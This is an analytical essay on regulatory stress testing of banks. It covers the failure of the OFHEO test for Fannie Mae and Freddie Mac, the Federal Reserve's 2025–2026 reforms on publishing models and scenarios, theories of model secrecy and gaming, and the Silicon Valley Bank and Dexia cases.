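Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of the country's mortgage debt. Their regulator had by then been stress testing them for six years, starting well before the large banks had a regulatory stress test.

Congress set out the main features of the test in a 1992 law, which also created a regulator to run it, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress. In the scenario, borrowers nationwide would default at rates based on the worst regional experience on record, and interest rates would either rise or fall steeply. The company then had to hold another 30 percent on top of that amount to cover management and operational failures.

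OFHEO based the worst regional experience on mortgages made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where falling oil prices had hurt the economy. It did not complete the rule until 2001 and began enforcing it in 2002. The rule included the equations and their coefficients, so anyone with the data could follow the calculation. OFHEO ran the test every quarter on the companies' current holdings.

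Both companies kept passing the test, and at the end of 2007 Fannie Mae had roughly twice the required capital. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $187 billion into them.

Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the failure in a 2015 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They focused on the part of the test that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform, and found two faults. OFHEO had left the model and its coefficients unchanged the whole time the rule was in force, and the path of house prices in the scenario was too mild. They showed that each fault made the test significantly underestimate credit losses, and therefore the capital the companies needed.

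The first fault is easy to miss because the test used fresh data every quarter. Suppose that in a housing slump, 5 percent of ordinary borrowers default, while 20 percent of those who did not have to document their income do. When the regulator fits its model, only 5 percent of loans belong to the second group, so the overall default rate is 5.75 percent. A few years later that group's share has risen to 30 percent, and the true rate would be 9.5 percent. If the model does not distinguish between the two groups, it still predicts 5.75 percent, about 40 percent too low. Adding the newest loans every quarter does not help, because the model treats them like the old ones.

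The second fault was in the scenario, so better equations could not have fixed it. A regional slump from the 1980s must have looked like a harsh standard in 1992, when the country had not had a steep national fall in house prices since the Great Depression. It looked much less harsh after several years of rapid price rises, because prices then had further to fall. To account for this, the Federal Reserve's current guide for house prices uses a larger fall when prices are high relative to incomes.

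Barr cites the paper as a warning about public comment on stress tests. He says the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing risks, "with dire consequences". The comparison is partly fair, because OFHEO had written the equations into a regulation and needed a new rulemaking to change them, which probably discouraged it from trying. But OFHEO was also a small agency supervising two politically powerful companies, and it might have been slow to revise a secret model too. The case is strong evidence that a model becomes dangerous when nobody updates it, but weaker evidence that publishing a model stops people from updating it.

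### The American reform of 2025 and 2026

The American reform began with a legal dispute. Banks had long complained that the Federal Reserve set their capital requirements using models and scenarios they could not fully see or comment on. In December 2024 the Board promised to consult the public on both, and banking trade associations sued that month. Michelle Bowman, now the vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

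In April 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to reduce yearly swings in the buffer. On 24 October 2025, the Board voted six to one to consult on the remaining changes. The Federal Reserve would publish full documentation of its models every year, invite comment on any material change to them, and publish each year's scenarios for comment before using them.

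The consultation also affects the test's timing. The test has used banks' balance sheets from 31 December, and the Federal Reserve has had to give banks the scenarios by 15 February. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the proposal would move the balance sheet date to 30 September. Results would still be due in June, so each bank's figures would be nearly nine months old when published instead of six.

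The Board did not propose to write the models into law, as OFHEO had done, but the first question in its 2025 proposal mentions the option of turning the models into text and putting that text into the Board's regulations. That would be close to OFHEO's design. Under the approach the Board preferred, it can still make small changes without consultation, and how much it can change this way depends on how it defines a material change.

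The Board had planned to introduce revised models in the 2026 test, but it extended the comment period by a month, to 21 February 2026, to give people more time to study them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the Board would therefore run the test mostly with the previous year's models. The Federal Reserve (2026) was still reviewing the comments when the results came out in June.

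The stress capital buffers stayed unchanged. Barr (2026) had dissented in February from the decision to freeze them, because he wanted them to reflect the banks' latest risks and not "outdated levels".

Some banks' capital buffers are based on old data. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) shows that Regions Financial and Santander's American business did not take part in the 2025 stress test, so their buffers still depend on results from 2024. The 2024 test started from balance sheets at the end of 2023, which will be three years old by the end of 2026.

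However, the freeze probably did not lower requirements overall. Capital fell so little in the 2026 test that new buffers based on it would probably have been lower for several banks. UBS's American business, for example, has a buffer of 5.2 percent, which a milder result would have reduced. Banks already at the 2.5 percent floor, such as PNC, Truist and Wells Fargo, could not have received lower buffers. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Cook thought the freeze had the further advantage of giving banks less reason to adjust their balance sheets after seeing the draft scenario.

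The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. They include yearly comment, averaging, an updated framework for designing scenarios, and a new calendar. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two provisions in the final framework came from the public's responses. Also on 30 September, the Board opened another consultation, lasting 60 days, on how it models banks' non-interest income.

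### What averaging does

Under the new rules, a bank that takes part in two consecutive years will have a buffer based on the average of both results. 鲍 reports that averaging will start only in 2028, because the Board wants to include only results from models that have been through public comment. The Board had hoped to start much sooner, and in August 2025 it was still preparing to average that year's results with those of 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2025).

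The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about 50 percent. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging alone. Let R be a bank's test result in a given year, and ignore dividends and the floor. The buffer B in year t is then:

B(t) = (R(t) + R(t − 1)) / 2

The change from one year to the next is:

B(t) − B(t − 1) = (R(t) − R(t − 2)) / 2

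If the results vary randomly around a stable level, two results that are two years apart differ by about as much as two consecutive ones. Dividing that difference by two therefore gives half the typical change between consecutive results. The smaller change helps a bank plan, especially when results swing because of changes in the scenario rather than in the bank's own loans.

When a bank's risk is really changing, averaging makes its buffer lag behind. Suppose a bank's results are 3, 4 and 5 points in three successive years because it is making riskier loans. With two-year averaging, its buffer would be 3.5 points in the second year and 4.5 in the third, half a point too low each time. If the bank then became safer at the same rate, the buffer would be half a point too high. Averaging also keeps each scenario and set of models in use for an extra year, since half of every buffer comes from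 the previous test.

### Whether comment makes the test rigid

Barr predicts that public comment will make the models too hard to change. Banks keep inventing products, so the models need quick adjustments, which he expects a long public review each year to prevent. He also doubts that the staff can publish the models and scenarios, answer every comment and then run the test within a year. He points out that if the policy turns out badly, the Board cannot take back what it has published until the models have changed materially.

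The first year partly supports his view of the models. Bowman (2025) said in *Welcome remarks* that projected bank income depended too much on recent performance, a fault the Board planned to fix in the 2026 test. But the consultation delayed the revised models, so the 2026 test used much the same income model as before, which may partly explain why the banks lost so little capital.

Public comment did not noticeably delay the scenario, and the Board published the final version on 4 February 2026, before its usual deadline. Work on the models may have been slow only because the Board put all of them out for comment at once, whereas a normal year should involve only the material changes. The Federal Reserve was not especially quick before the reform either, since by Barr's own account it already phased in material model changes over two years.

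A consultation requirement will be harder to meet in a sudden crisis. If the Board had needed to consult on its extra scenarios in September 2020, it might not have had results by December. A rule can make an exception for emergencies, but a bank that dislikes its result would then have a reason to challenge the Board's use of the exception.

### Whether comment weakens the test

Barr's second prediction, which he calls a one-way ratchet, is that requirements will keep falling because banks object only to whatever overstates their losses.

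This can happen even if every objection is correct. Suppose a model has ten errors, each worth 0.1 percentage points of capital. Five overstate losses and five understate them, so the model's estimate of the industry's total losses is right. The banks find the five that overstate losses, and the supervisor fixes them. The model now has half as many errors, but it understates total losses by 0.5 percentage points.

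Bowman thinks public comment will make the models more reliable, help banks understand their requirements and increase confidence that the tests are fair. Governors Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller made similar arguments. Miran said that the test "has not yet faced the rigorous testing" that disclosure brings, and Waller expected the models and scenarios to keep improving. Their case is stronger for individual banks than for the industry as a whole, because errors that cancel out across 32 banks can still give one bank too small a buffer and give another a legitimate complaint that its buffer is too large.

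One of the five comments on the 2026 scenario gives Bowman's argument some support. According to the Federal Reserve, the commenter could not reproduce the Board's paths for output, income, inflation and short-term interest rates from the published documentation. The Board then published more detail and corrected an error in the documentation, according to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026). Nobody outside the Federal Reserve could have found the error if the documentation had not been published, though correcting it did not change the scenario's interest rates.

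The same round of comments gave little evidence of a ratchet. PwC, a consultancy that advises banks, concluded that the Federal Reserve had "largely held its ground" on severity and that some might wonder whether commenting was worth the effort. But the banks had less at stake than usual because the buffers were frozen. The Board took comments on the models separately, and those matter more for a ratchet because a change to a model affects every later test.

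The Board could weaken a ratchet by looking for errors that understate losses, which banks have no reason to report. It could, for instance, pay independent researchers to search the published models for them. Academics and campaign groups can already comment, but few have the staff or the loan data to check many models each year.

Barr would avoid the problem by no longer using the test to set capital requirements. He argues that the legal case for consultation would then disappear, and supervisors could change the models and scenarios whenever they saw a new risk. Most banks would instead have a fixed capital buffer of 2.5 percent, and those with large trading businesses would have a higher one. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, reportedly also wants a flexible supervisory test that does not determine capital. Barr admits that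 fixed buffers would reflect each bank's risks less closely, and he would let the Board set individual requirements in exceptional cases.

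## What happens when institutions know the scenario in advance

The Federal Reserve now invites public comment on its stress test scenario and models, so banks see both before it runs the test. A bank can respond by reducing its risks, as supervisors want. It can also look for an easy way to improve its result while staying just as risky, which supervisors call gaming. Disclosure makes both responses easier, and people disagree about which will be more common.

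### What a supervisor can disclose

A supervisor can disclose the scenario, the rules for making it, the loss model or the results, and different people gain and lose from each. People often argue about transparency as if these were a single choice.

| What the supervisor discloses | American practice | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario | By 15 February each year; since October 2025, a draft for comment first | Banks, which can plan their capital | The supervisor, if banks rearrange their holdings in time |
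| The rules for making it | Since 2013, with more detail since 2025 | Banks, and anyone checking that the supervisor is consistent | A supervisor who wants to test something unexpected |
| The loss model | An outline at first, more from 2019, and the full equations since October 2025 | Banks, and researchers who can look for errors | The public, if banks load up on assets whose risk the model understates |
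| The results | Each bank's, in every test except that of 2011 | Investors and sound banks | Weak banks, which may lose their funding |

Knowing a scenario in advance helps a bank game the test only if the bank can still change what it holds. The Federal Reserve used to publish the scenario weeks after the balance sheet date, too late for a bank to sell the loans that would do badly. The draft scenario for the 2026 test came out before that date, when banks could still sell. Moving the balance sheet date to 30 September removes that opportunity, although banks can still guess much of the next scenario from the published guides.

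Trading positions can change in a day, so the Federal Reserve picks a separate date for the market shock and reveals it only after it has passed. For the 2019 test, it chose 5 November 2018 and told the banks in March 2019. In *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing*, Flannery (2019) sees little harm in publishing the recession scenario as long as the models stay secret. He would keep the market shocks confidential, because a bank that knew them could drop the positions they would hit and keep its other risks.

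### Secret and published models

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents the first formal theory of whether a supervisor should publish its loss model. In the theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the supervisor has only a rough estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people would bear part of the cost if the bank failed. Society is better off with the risky asset only if the asset would keep enough of its value in a crisis.

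A bank that chooses the risky asset passes the test if the supervisor's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price. Let u be the bank's gain if it passes, c the cost of failing and p the chance of passing. The bank takes the risk only if:

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0, which means p ≥ c / (u + c)

Suppose a bank can make any one of three loans, and would gain $2 million if it then passes the stress test but lose $6 million if it fails. A loan is worth making only if the bank has at least a 75 percent chance of passing. Loans A and B would be good for society and loan C would be bad. If the test's model is secret, the bank puts its chance of passing at 90 percent with A, 60 percent with B and 20 percent with C. It therefore makes only loan A, so secrecy prevents the good loan B as well as the bad loan C.

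If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank no longer has to guess. It makes every loan that passes the model, including C in the one case in five where the model overrates it. The bank's own knowledge of the loan no longer affects its choice.

The supervisor could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If a lower pass mark raised the chances of passing to 95, 80 and 40 percent, the bank would make both good loans and still avoid C. Leitner and Williams prove that a supervisor who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full publication.

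That result can fail when banks differ. A second bank that would lose only $1 million by failing needs only a 33 percent chance of passing to make a loan. It would not make loan C under the original pass mark but would under the easier one, so a pass mark that suits the cautious bank leads the other to take too much risk. If banks differ enough and all face the same pass mark, publishing the model is better than hiding it. This exception matters in practice because a credit card lender and a trading bank are very different businesses but have the same legal minimum.

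A supervisor can also disclose part of what it knows. It might promise to tell the bank whenever its model rates an asset very highly, and otherwise stay silent. Silence then makes the bank more careful. However, Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that a high rating gives the bank a "green light" to buy an asset it knows to be bad. The final version of the paper (Leitner and Williams, 2023) finds that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk, or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

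The theory fits the American test of the 2010s better than the present one. Until 2020, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan and restrict its payouts to shareholders, a public failure that embarrassed the bank. Now a bad result mostly means that the bank must hold a larger capital buffer. If it misjudges the model's result by half a percentage point, it has to hold half a point more capital, which gives it less reason to turn down a good loan than the risk of a public failure did.

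### Publishing the results

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that telling investors which banks are weak can do harm. Suppose ten banks each need to raise $80 million by selling their assets, which are worth $100 million at a sound bank and nothing at an unsound one. If one bank is unsound and nobody knows which, each bank's assets are worth $90 million on average, so investors fund all ten. If the supervisor names the unsound bank, investors won't fund it and it fails. Until then, the banks had in effect been insuring one another. Economists call the loss of this insurance through disclosure the Hirshleifer effect.

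If five of the ten banks are unsound, the average value is only $50 million and investors fund none of them. Some disclosure helps in this case, because if the supervisor names four of the unsound banks, the other six are worth about $83 million on average and all six are funded. If the supervisor named all five, only the five sound banks would be funded. The American stress test of 2009 began in something like this second situation, with investors unwilling to trust any large bank.

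The example assumes that keeping an unsound bank open does no further damage, which is often false. Flannery thinks publishing results may help most by forcing supervisors to deal with a weak bank promptly instead of letting its losses grow. He points out that supervisors have let some large banks operate for years with too little capital.

Some also worry that official results will replace private research, but the evidence so far is reassuring. Flannery et al. (2017) found that more analysts followed the tested banks after the tests began, and that the analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate.

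### Hedges that worked only in the test

The clearest American case of gaming dates from the late 2010s. According to Barr, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Suppose a bank pays $5 million for a three-month contract that pays $1 billion if share prices halve. If the test assumes that the bank keeps this protection throughout the recession, its projected losses fall by $1 billion. In a real crisis, share prices might take 18 months to halve. The bank would have to renew the contract five times while sellers raised the price, and would probably stop renewing before the payout came. Barr says keeping the hedges would have become prohibitively expensive once a downturn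 began.

Barr cites the hedges as a reason not to publish the models, but the banks bought the hedges while the models were still secret. They only needed to know that the test would simulate a deep recession, which they could tell from earlier scenarios and the published rules. The episode is better evidence against using much the same scenario every year. Supervisors eventually stopped the hedging. Barr gives no names or exact sums, so it is hard to judge how widespread it was.

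Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have done something similar with a test whose models were fully public. The test assumed that interest rates rose or fell by as much as 6 percentage points and stayed there for ten years. Flannery cites a 2003 paper by Dwight Jaffee, which argues that the companies could hedge against those particular movements and still take other kinds of interest rate risk.

### How predictable the results became

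In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) studied the 18 banks tested in 2012, 2013 and 2014. They compared each bank's projected loss on each main type of loan with the previous year's figure. The correlation was 0.96 between the first two tests and 0.99 between the last two, where 1 would mean that one year's projected losses predicted the next year's perfectly.

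Much of this predictability comes from bank size. A bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will lose roughly ten times as much on them every year. A fairer measure is the loss rate, the loss divided by the value of the loans. Loss rates were less predictable than total losses, but they became more predictable. Across all loan types, the correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.90, excluding one outlier for Goldman Sachs. It rose from 0.66 to 0.98 for credit cards, but only from 0.10 to 0.41 for second mortgages.

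Glasserman and Tangirala were more surprised by a comparison within the 2014 test, which put 30 banks through two different recessions. Each scenario set the path of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could easily have hurt different kinds of loans. But when they plotted a bank's loss rates in the severe recession against those in the milder one, the points lay almost on a straight line. At Bank of America, for example, losses on all seven types of loan were a bit more than 25 percent higher in the severe recession. Supervisors learned very little from the second scenario that they could not have worked out from the first. Glasserman and Tangirala think the pattern comes from the testing process and doubt that real losses would behave this way.

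They also checked whether investors learned anything. On the day after the 2014 results came out, the correlation between a bank's projected loss rate and the unexpected part of its share price movement was 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Flannery disputes this method because a large loss can be good news if investors had feared a larger one. He and his co-authors measured the size of price movements in either direction, and found unusually large ones around every round of results up to 2018. Both findings can be right, since the loan losses may have been predictable while investors still learned something from the trading losses and from the Federal Reserve's decisions on payouts, which came out at about the same time.

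A bank's results can be predictable without gaming, since they should change slowly if its loans do, as Glasserman and Tangirala acknowledge. *Stress testing convergence* (Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane, 2016) found that results kept getting more predictable up to 2016. According to Flannery, this let banks manage their capital more tightly. The equations were secret throughout, but banks learned a good deal from repetition alone, so secrecy did not make the tests surprising.

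### Model monoculture

The Federal Reserve used to warn about publishing its models. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) quotes these warnings and urges the Board to withdraw its reforms. In a court filing, the Board said that disclosure would create a "model monoculture" in which all banks have similar internal models. In 2019 it warned that large banks might also end up holding similar assets. Barr makes both arguments against the reforms.

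The fear is that once banks can see the Federal Reserve's estimate of a loan's risk, they will give it more weight, because only the Fed's estimate affects their capital requirements. A bank would eventually spend less on its own estimates and make more of the loans that the Fed's model treats as safe. If other banks did the same, a mistake in that model would affect them all.

Suppose ten banks use separate models, and each model has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger in a new type of loan. On average, two banks will buy too many of these loans. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten instead copy an official model that is just as accurate, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten make the mistake is 20 percent. A country can usually cope with two troubled banks, because the others can take over their customers.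 Real banks' models share data and methods, so their errors are never fully independent, and the difference between using separate models and copying the official one is smaller than in this example.

The crowding has good precedents, though they come from ordinary capital rules. Before 2008, those rules required very little capital against mortgage securities with the top credit rating, and Flannery thinks this almost certainly affected banks' holdings of them. The rules also once required no capital for promises to lend that lasted less than a year, so banks offered many that lasted 364 days.

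Evidence from the stress tests themselves is much thinner. Flannery reviews several studies of how the tests affected lending. Barrett and Berrospide looked at banks for which the Federal Reserve projected less capital than the bank's own model did. These banks should have lent less if they followed the official model, but data from 2013 to 2016 show no such effect. Flannery and his co-authors looked at separate types of loan from 2013 to 2015 and found no link either.

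Small business loans are a partial exception. Francisco Covas, who has also written for a banking lobby group, argues that the tested banks cut back on these loans because the test is too harsh on them. Acharya and colleagues found that the tested banks reduced several kinds of lending, and that business activity then fell in the affected counties. Cortés and colleagues also found that the tested banks cut small business lending, mostly where they had no branches, but that smaller banks made up the difference.

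So there is some evidence that banks retreat from loans the test penalizes, but none in these studies that they crowd into loans it favours. However, the models were secret throughout the period studied, and the theory predicts the least crowding when models are secret. The equations have been public only since October 2025, and large loan books take years to change. American rules still require the largest banks to run their own stress tests, which should preserve some independent modelling unless banks copy the official equations.

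Even partial disclosure could lead banks to hold similar portfolios. Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has published the losses its models project for sample portfolios of credit card and business loans. Leitner and Williams warn that banks may move towards portfolios like the samples because they know how the supervisor will treat those portfolios.

### The banks' case

A stress capital buffer is a legal requirement that can tie up billions of dollars, and until 2025 a bank could not see the equations behind its own. In December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and others sued the Federal Reserve Board in a federal court in Ohio. They argue that the stress test models and scenarios work like binding rules, so the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules, requires the Board to publish them and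 take comments first.

The complaint would matter less if the models were known to be accurate. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking them, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, similarly argues that different modelling assumptions can produce very different results. Even Flannery, who opposes publication, cites research showing that reasonable changes to a model's equations or data can alter its loss estimates substantially, especially under stress.

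Banks also say that they have to hold extra capital in case the hidden model produces a higher buffer than they expected. For example, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets that can predict its buffer only to within one percentage point would hold an extra point, or $5 billion, to be safe. If publishing the model let the bank predict its buffer to within half a point, it could use $2.5 billion of that capital to support more lending or pay it to shareholders.

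Flannery doubts that the uncertainty is so expensive. In the late 1990s, long before the stress tests, the capital ratios of the 100 largest American banking groups averaged 75 percent above the minimum, so banks evidently have other reasons to keep a cushion. Only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned payouts after seeing their results in 2018, and two of 18 in 2019. He concedes that there may have been few bad surprises because the cushions were large. Barr also expects publication to shrink the cushions, but he considers this a drawback, because the extra capital would absorb losses in a real crisis.

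Both sides' arguments depend on how wrong the models are. If a model measured every risk correctly, a bank could improve its result only by becoming safer, and publishing the model would do no harm. The less accurate the model is, the more a bank can gain by exploiting it, but the more unfair it is to hold the bank to a model it can't see. Publication is therefore a bet that outsiders will find the errors, and the Board will correct them, faster than banks can exploit them. The Board has committed to answering substantive comments on material model changes before making those changes. This should help with errors that raise a bank's requirement, but probably not with errors that lower it.

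### Taking the test out of the capital rules

Barr's plan to end the link between the test and capital requirements would avoid this choice, because the Board could then keep its models confidential. The Dodd-Frank Act would still require the Board to run the test every year, and Barr would have it keep publishing each bank's results, so investors would lose little.

His fixed buffers would be large enough to keep total capital about the same. For the large trading banks, he suggests basing the higher buffer on the risks in their trading books. If later tests showed that the fixed amounts were too low or too high, the Board would consult the public before changing them. Banks could comment on the buffers through that consultation, but they would have no say in the test.

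Feldberg and Metrick (2019) made a similar argument before the lawsuit. In *Stress Tests and Policy*, they wrote that outside a crisis, supervisors should use the tests to learn about emerging risks and should be wary of forcing rapid changes in individual banks' capital.

Banks can game a fixed rule too, as they did with the 364-day promises, so Barr's plan would move some of the gaming from the test to the capital rules. This is probably still an improvement, because a confidential test would be more likely to reveal what the banks were doing. But the supervisor would then have to use its own judgement to act against a bank that met every formal requirement. Flannery's evidence that supervisors have tolerated weak banks for years is a reason to doubt that it always would. The Board kept the link in its final rules of September 2026.

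## What a single scenario leaves out, and the other designs supervisors use

Barr wants to separate the American stress test from capital requirements partly so that the Federal Reserve can run more scenarios. Barr argues that crises reach banks through many channels, so supervisors learn more from testing a bank against a range of risks than against one recession. The Dodd-Frank Act already lets the Federal Reserve use several scenarios, but only one counts towards a bank's capital buffer.

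What he wants to improve is coverage, the share of serious dangers that a set of scenarios would reveal:

coverage = dangers that at least one scenario reveals ÷ all serious dangers

Suppose any of five things could make a bank fail: mass defaults by borrowers, a fall in interest rates, a rise in interest rates, a run by depositors or a cyberattack. A scenario with a recession and falling interest rates reveals the first two, so its coverage is 2 in 5. A recession twice as deep, with the same fall in rates, is more severe, but its coverage is still 2 in 5. Adding a milder scenario with rising rates increases coverage to 3 in 5.

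Nobody can calculate coverage for a real bank, because nobody has a complete list of the dangers. Supervisors can still compare two sets of scenarios, or look back after a bank fails and ask what its tests missed. Even if the scenario included the danger, the loss model may have left it out, or the bank may never have taken the test.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers were raising a lot of money from investors and depositing it. Most of these deposits were too large for government insurance to cover. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low, and rates rose steeply in 2022.

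Rising interest rates reduce the value of existing bonds. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5 percent a year and similar new bonds pay 4 percent, the old one is worth about 80 percent of its face value, because a buyer wants a discount to make up for the lower payments.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its customers took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion.

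The Federal Reserve had rarely tested for rising rates. CU Times (2023) reported that, except in 2013 and 2015, its scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term rates. In the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), short-term rates stay near zero and the ten-year government rate drops from about 1.5 to 0.75 percent. That drop would raise the value of the bond in the example by about 7 percent, so the scenario would have shown a paper profit on the kind of bonds whose losses ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The same document also included a separate market shock with rising government bond rates, but it applied only to banks with large trading operations.

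ABA Banking Journal attributes the gap to the Federal Reserve's use of recession scenarios. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so a typical recession scenario has falling rates. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* reported that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke in June 2023 of "the natural human tendency to fight the last war". The stress tests had focused on loan losses because those had caused much of the damage in 2008.

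But the scenario cannot have failed to catch Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank never took the Federal Reserve's test.

| Test | Did Silicon Valley Bank have to take it? |
|---|---|
| Yearly stress test run by the bank itself | From 2014 to 2018, until a change in the law ended the requirement |
| The Federal Reserve's stress test | Never. Its first would have been in 2024 |
| Capital plan for normal and stressful conditions | From 2022, with the first plan due that April |
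| The bank's own liquidity tests, which check whether it could pay out enough cash in a crisis | Every quarter from the middle of 2022. It repeatedly failed them |

Silicon Valley Bank's average assets crossed the stress test's $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules gave newcomers a long transition period, and banks of its size were tested only every two years. Charles Schwab had waited about as long for its first test, crossing the threshold in 2019 and taking the test in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The Federal Reserve calculates that under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have taken its first test in 2020 and another every year after that.

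Those earlier tests probably would not have saved it, because all three would have used scenarios with low or falling rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) makes this point about rates in the 2022 scenario. BNN Bloomberg reported that Daniel Tarullo, who once led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, thought including the bank in that year's test would have made little difference.

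Even a scenario with rising rates might have missed the problem. American rules let a bank of this size ignore changes in the market value of its bonds when calculating its capital. If it had counted the losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, its capital ratio at the end of 2022 would have been 10.4 percent instead of 12.1, which was still comfortable. Neither calculation included about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, which exceeded its entire $13.7 billion of capital. Those losses mattered only if the bank had to sell the bonds to pay depositors, and a test of capital over nine quarters does not include a two-day run.

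The end in 2018 of the tests that banks ran themselves may have mattered more than the delay to the official one, because those tests would have required the bank to write scenarios around its own weaknesses. With a huge portfolio of long-term bonds, it should have thought of rising interest rates. But its managers showed little interest in bad news. They responded to failed liquidity tests partly by switching to less cautious assumptions, and during 2022 they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates.

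An independent review published in September 2026 found that Federal Reserve staff knew, or should have known, about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). Bowman has since said they knew at least nine months before the failure (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). The scenarios did leave out rising rates, but the bank's failure is weaker evidence that this omission did harm than people often assume. Supervisors would have learned little from a scenario with rising rates, though a published bad result might have made it harder for them to wait.

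The Federal Reserve's main scenario still combines a recession with falling rates. The Fed notes that rates fell by less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, which gave banks smaller paper gains on their bonds.

### Dexia

The case of Dexia, a French and Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, is a better example of a stress test missing a danger, because Dexia took the test and did well. In July 2011 the EBA published results for 90 European banks. Dexia's capital ratio in the adverse scenario was 10.4 percent, more than twice the pass mark of 5 percent. Less than three months later it needed a rescue. The Belgian government bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

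Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds by borrowing for short periods, and in the summer of 2011 many lenders refused to renew. It also held many contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. When rates fell instead, Dexia had to give the other parties tens of billions of euros in cash as security. Its hedges were sound in that its loans gained value as the contracts lost it, but a gain on a 20-year loan to a town council did not give Dexia the cash it needed.

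The EBA's test made borrowing more expensive for banks but did not allow for lenders refusing to renew their loans. Suppose a bank has €10 billion in cash and must repay €30 billion of loans within a month. If lenders refuse to renew half of those loans, the bank needs €15 billion and fails, whatever its capital ratio. A deeper recession in the scenario would not have revealed this risk, because the test did not count cash.

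The scenario was also mild on government debt, the main worry in Europe that summer, and included no default by a euro area government. Banks had to apply lower market prices to the government bonds they traded, but they only had to set aside modest sums against the much larger amounts they meant to keep. Dexia held a lot of Greek and Italian bonds, and doubts about their value helped frighten its lenders.

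### Extra scenarios for information

The simplest way to cover more risks is to run more scenarios. The US Federal Reserve cut the number of scenarios in its stress test after the 2018 law, but began adding exploratory scenarios after Barr took over supervision in 2022. The exploratory scenarios do not affect any bank's capital requirement.

The Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2024) applied two extra economic scenarios to the 31 banks in that year's test and two extra market shocks to the eight largest. Both economic scenarios combined a recession with inflation, rising interest rates and a shock to deposits. Unemployment reached 10 percent and inflation 6 percent in the harsher scenario, compared with 6.7 and 5.3 percent in the milder one.

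The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.7 to 10.0 percent in the harsher scenario and to 11.6 percent in the milder one. The 2.7-point fall in the harsher scenario was almost the same as the 2.8-point fall in that year's main test. The deposit shock alone took between 2 and 2.5 points off the ratio, but banks also earned more interest on their loans, which more than covered the extra cost of deposits.

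That is reassuring about high interest rates, but less so about runs. The Federal Reserve assumed that a fifth of non-interest-bearing deposits would move at once into interest-bearing accounts, which would raise the banks' costs, but the money would stay in the banks. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day, yet the exercise designed after its failure did not include withdrawals like these.

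In the first market shock, long-term interest rates jumped and the dollar weakened, while in the second, rates fell and the dollar rose. In both, the five hedge funds that owed each bank the most failed. Total losses were similar, at 1.0 to 1.2 percent of the banks' risk-weighted assets, but different hedge funds caused the largest losses in each shock. Their defaults cost the banks between $13 billion and $22 billion. A supervisor who used only one of the shocks would have missed the funds that caused the largest losses in the other.

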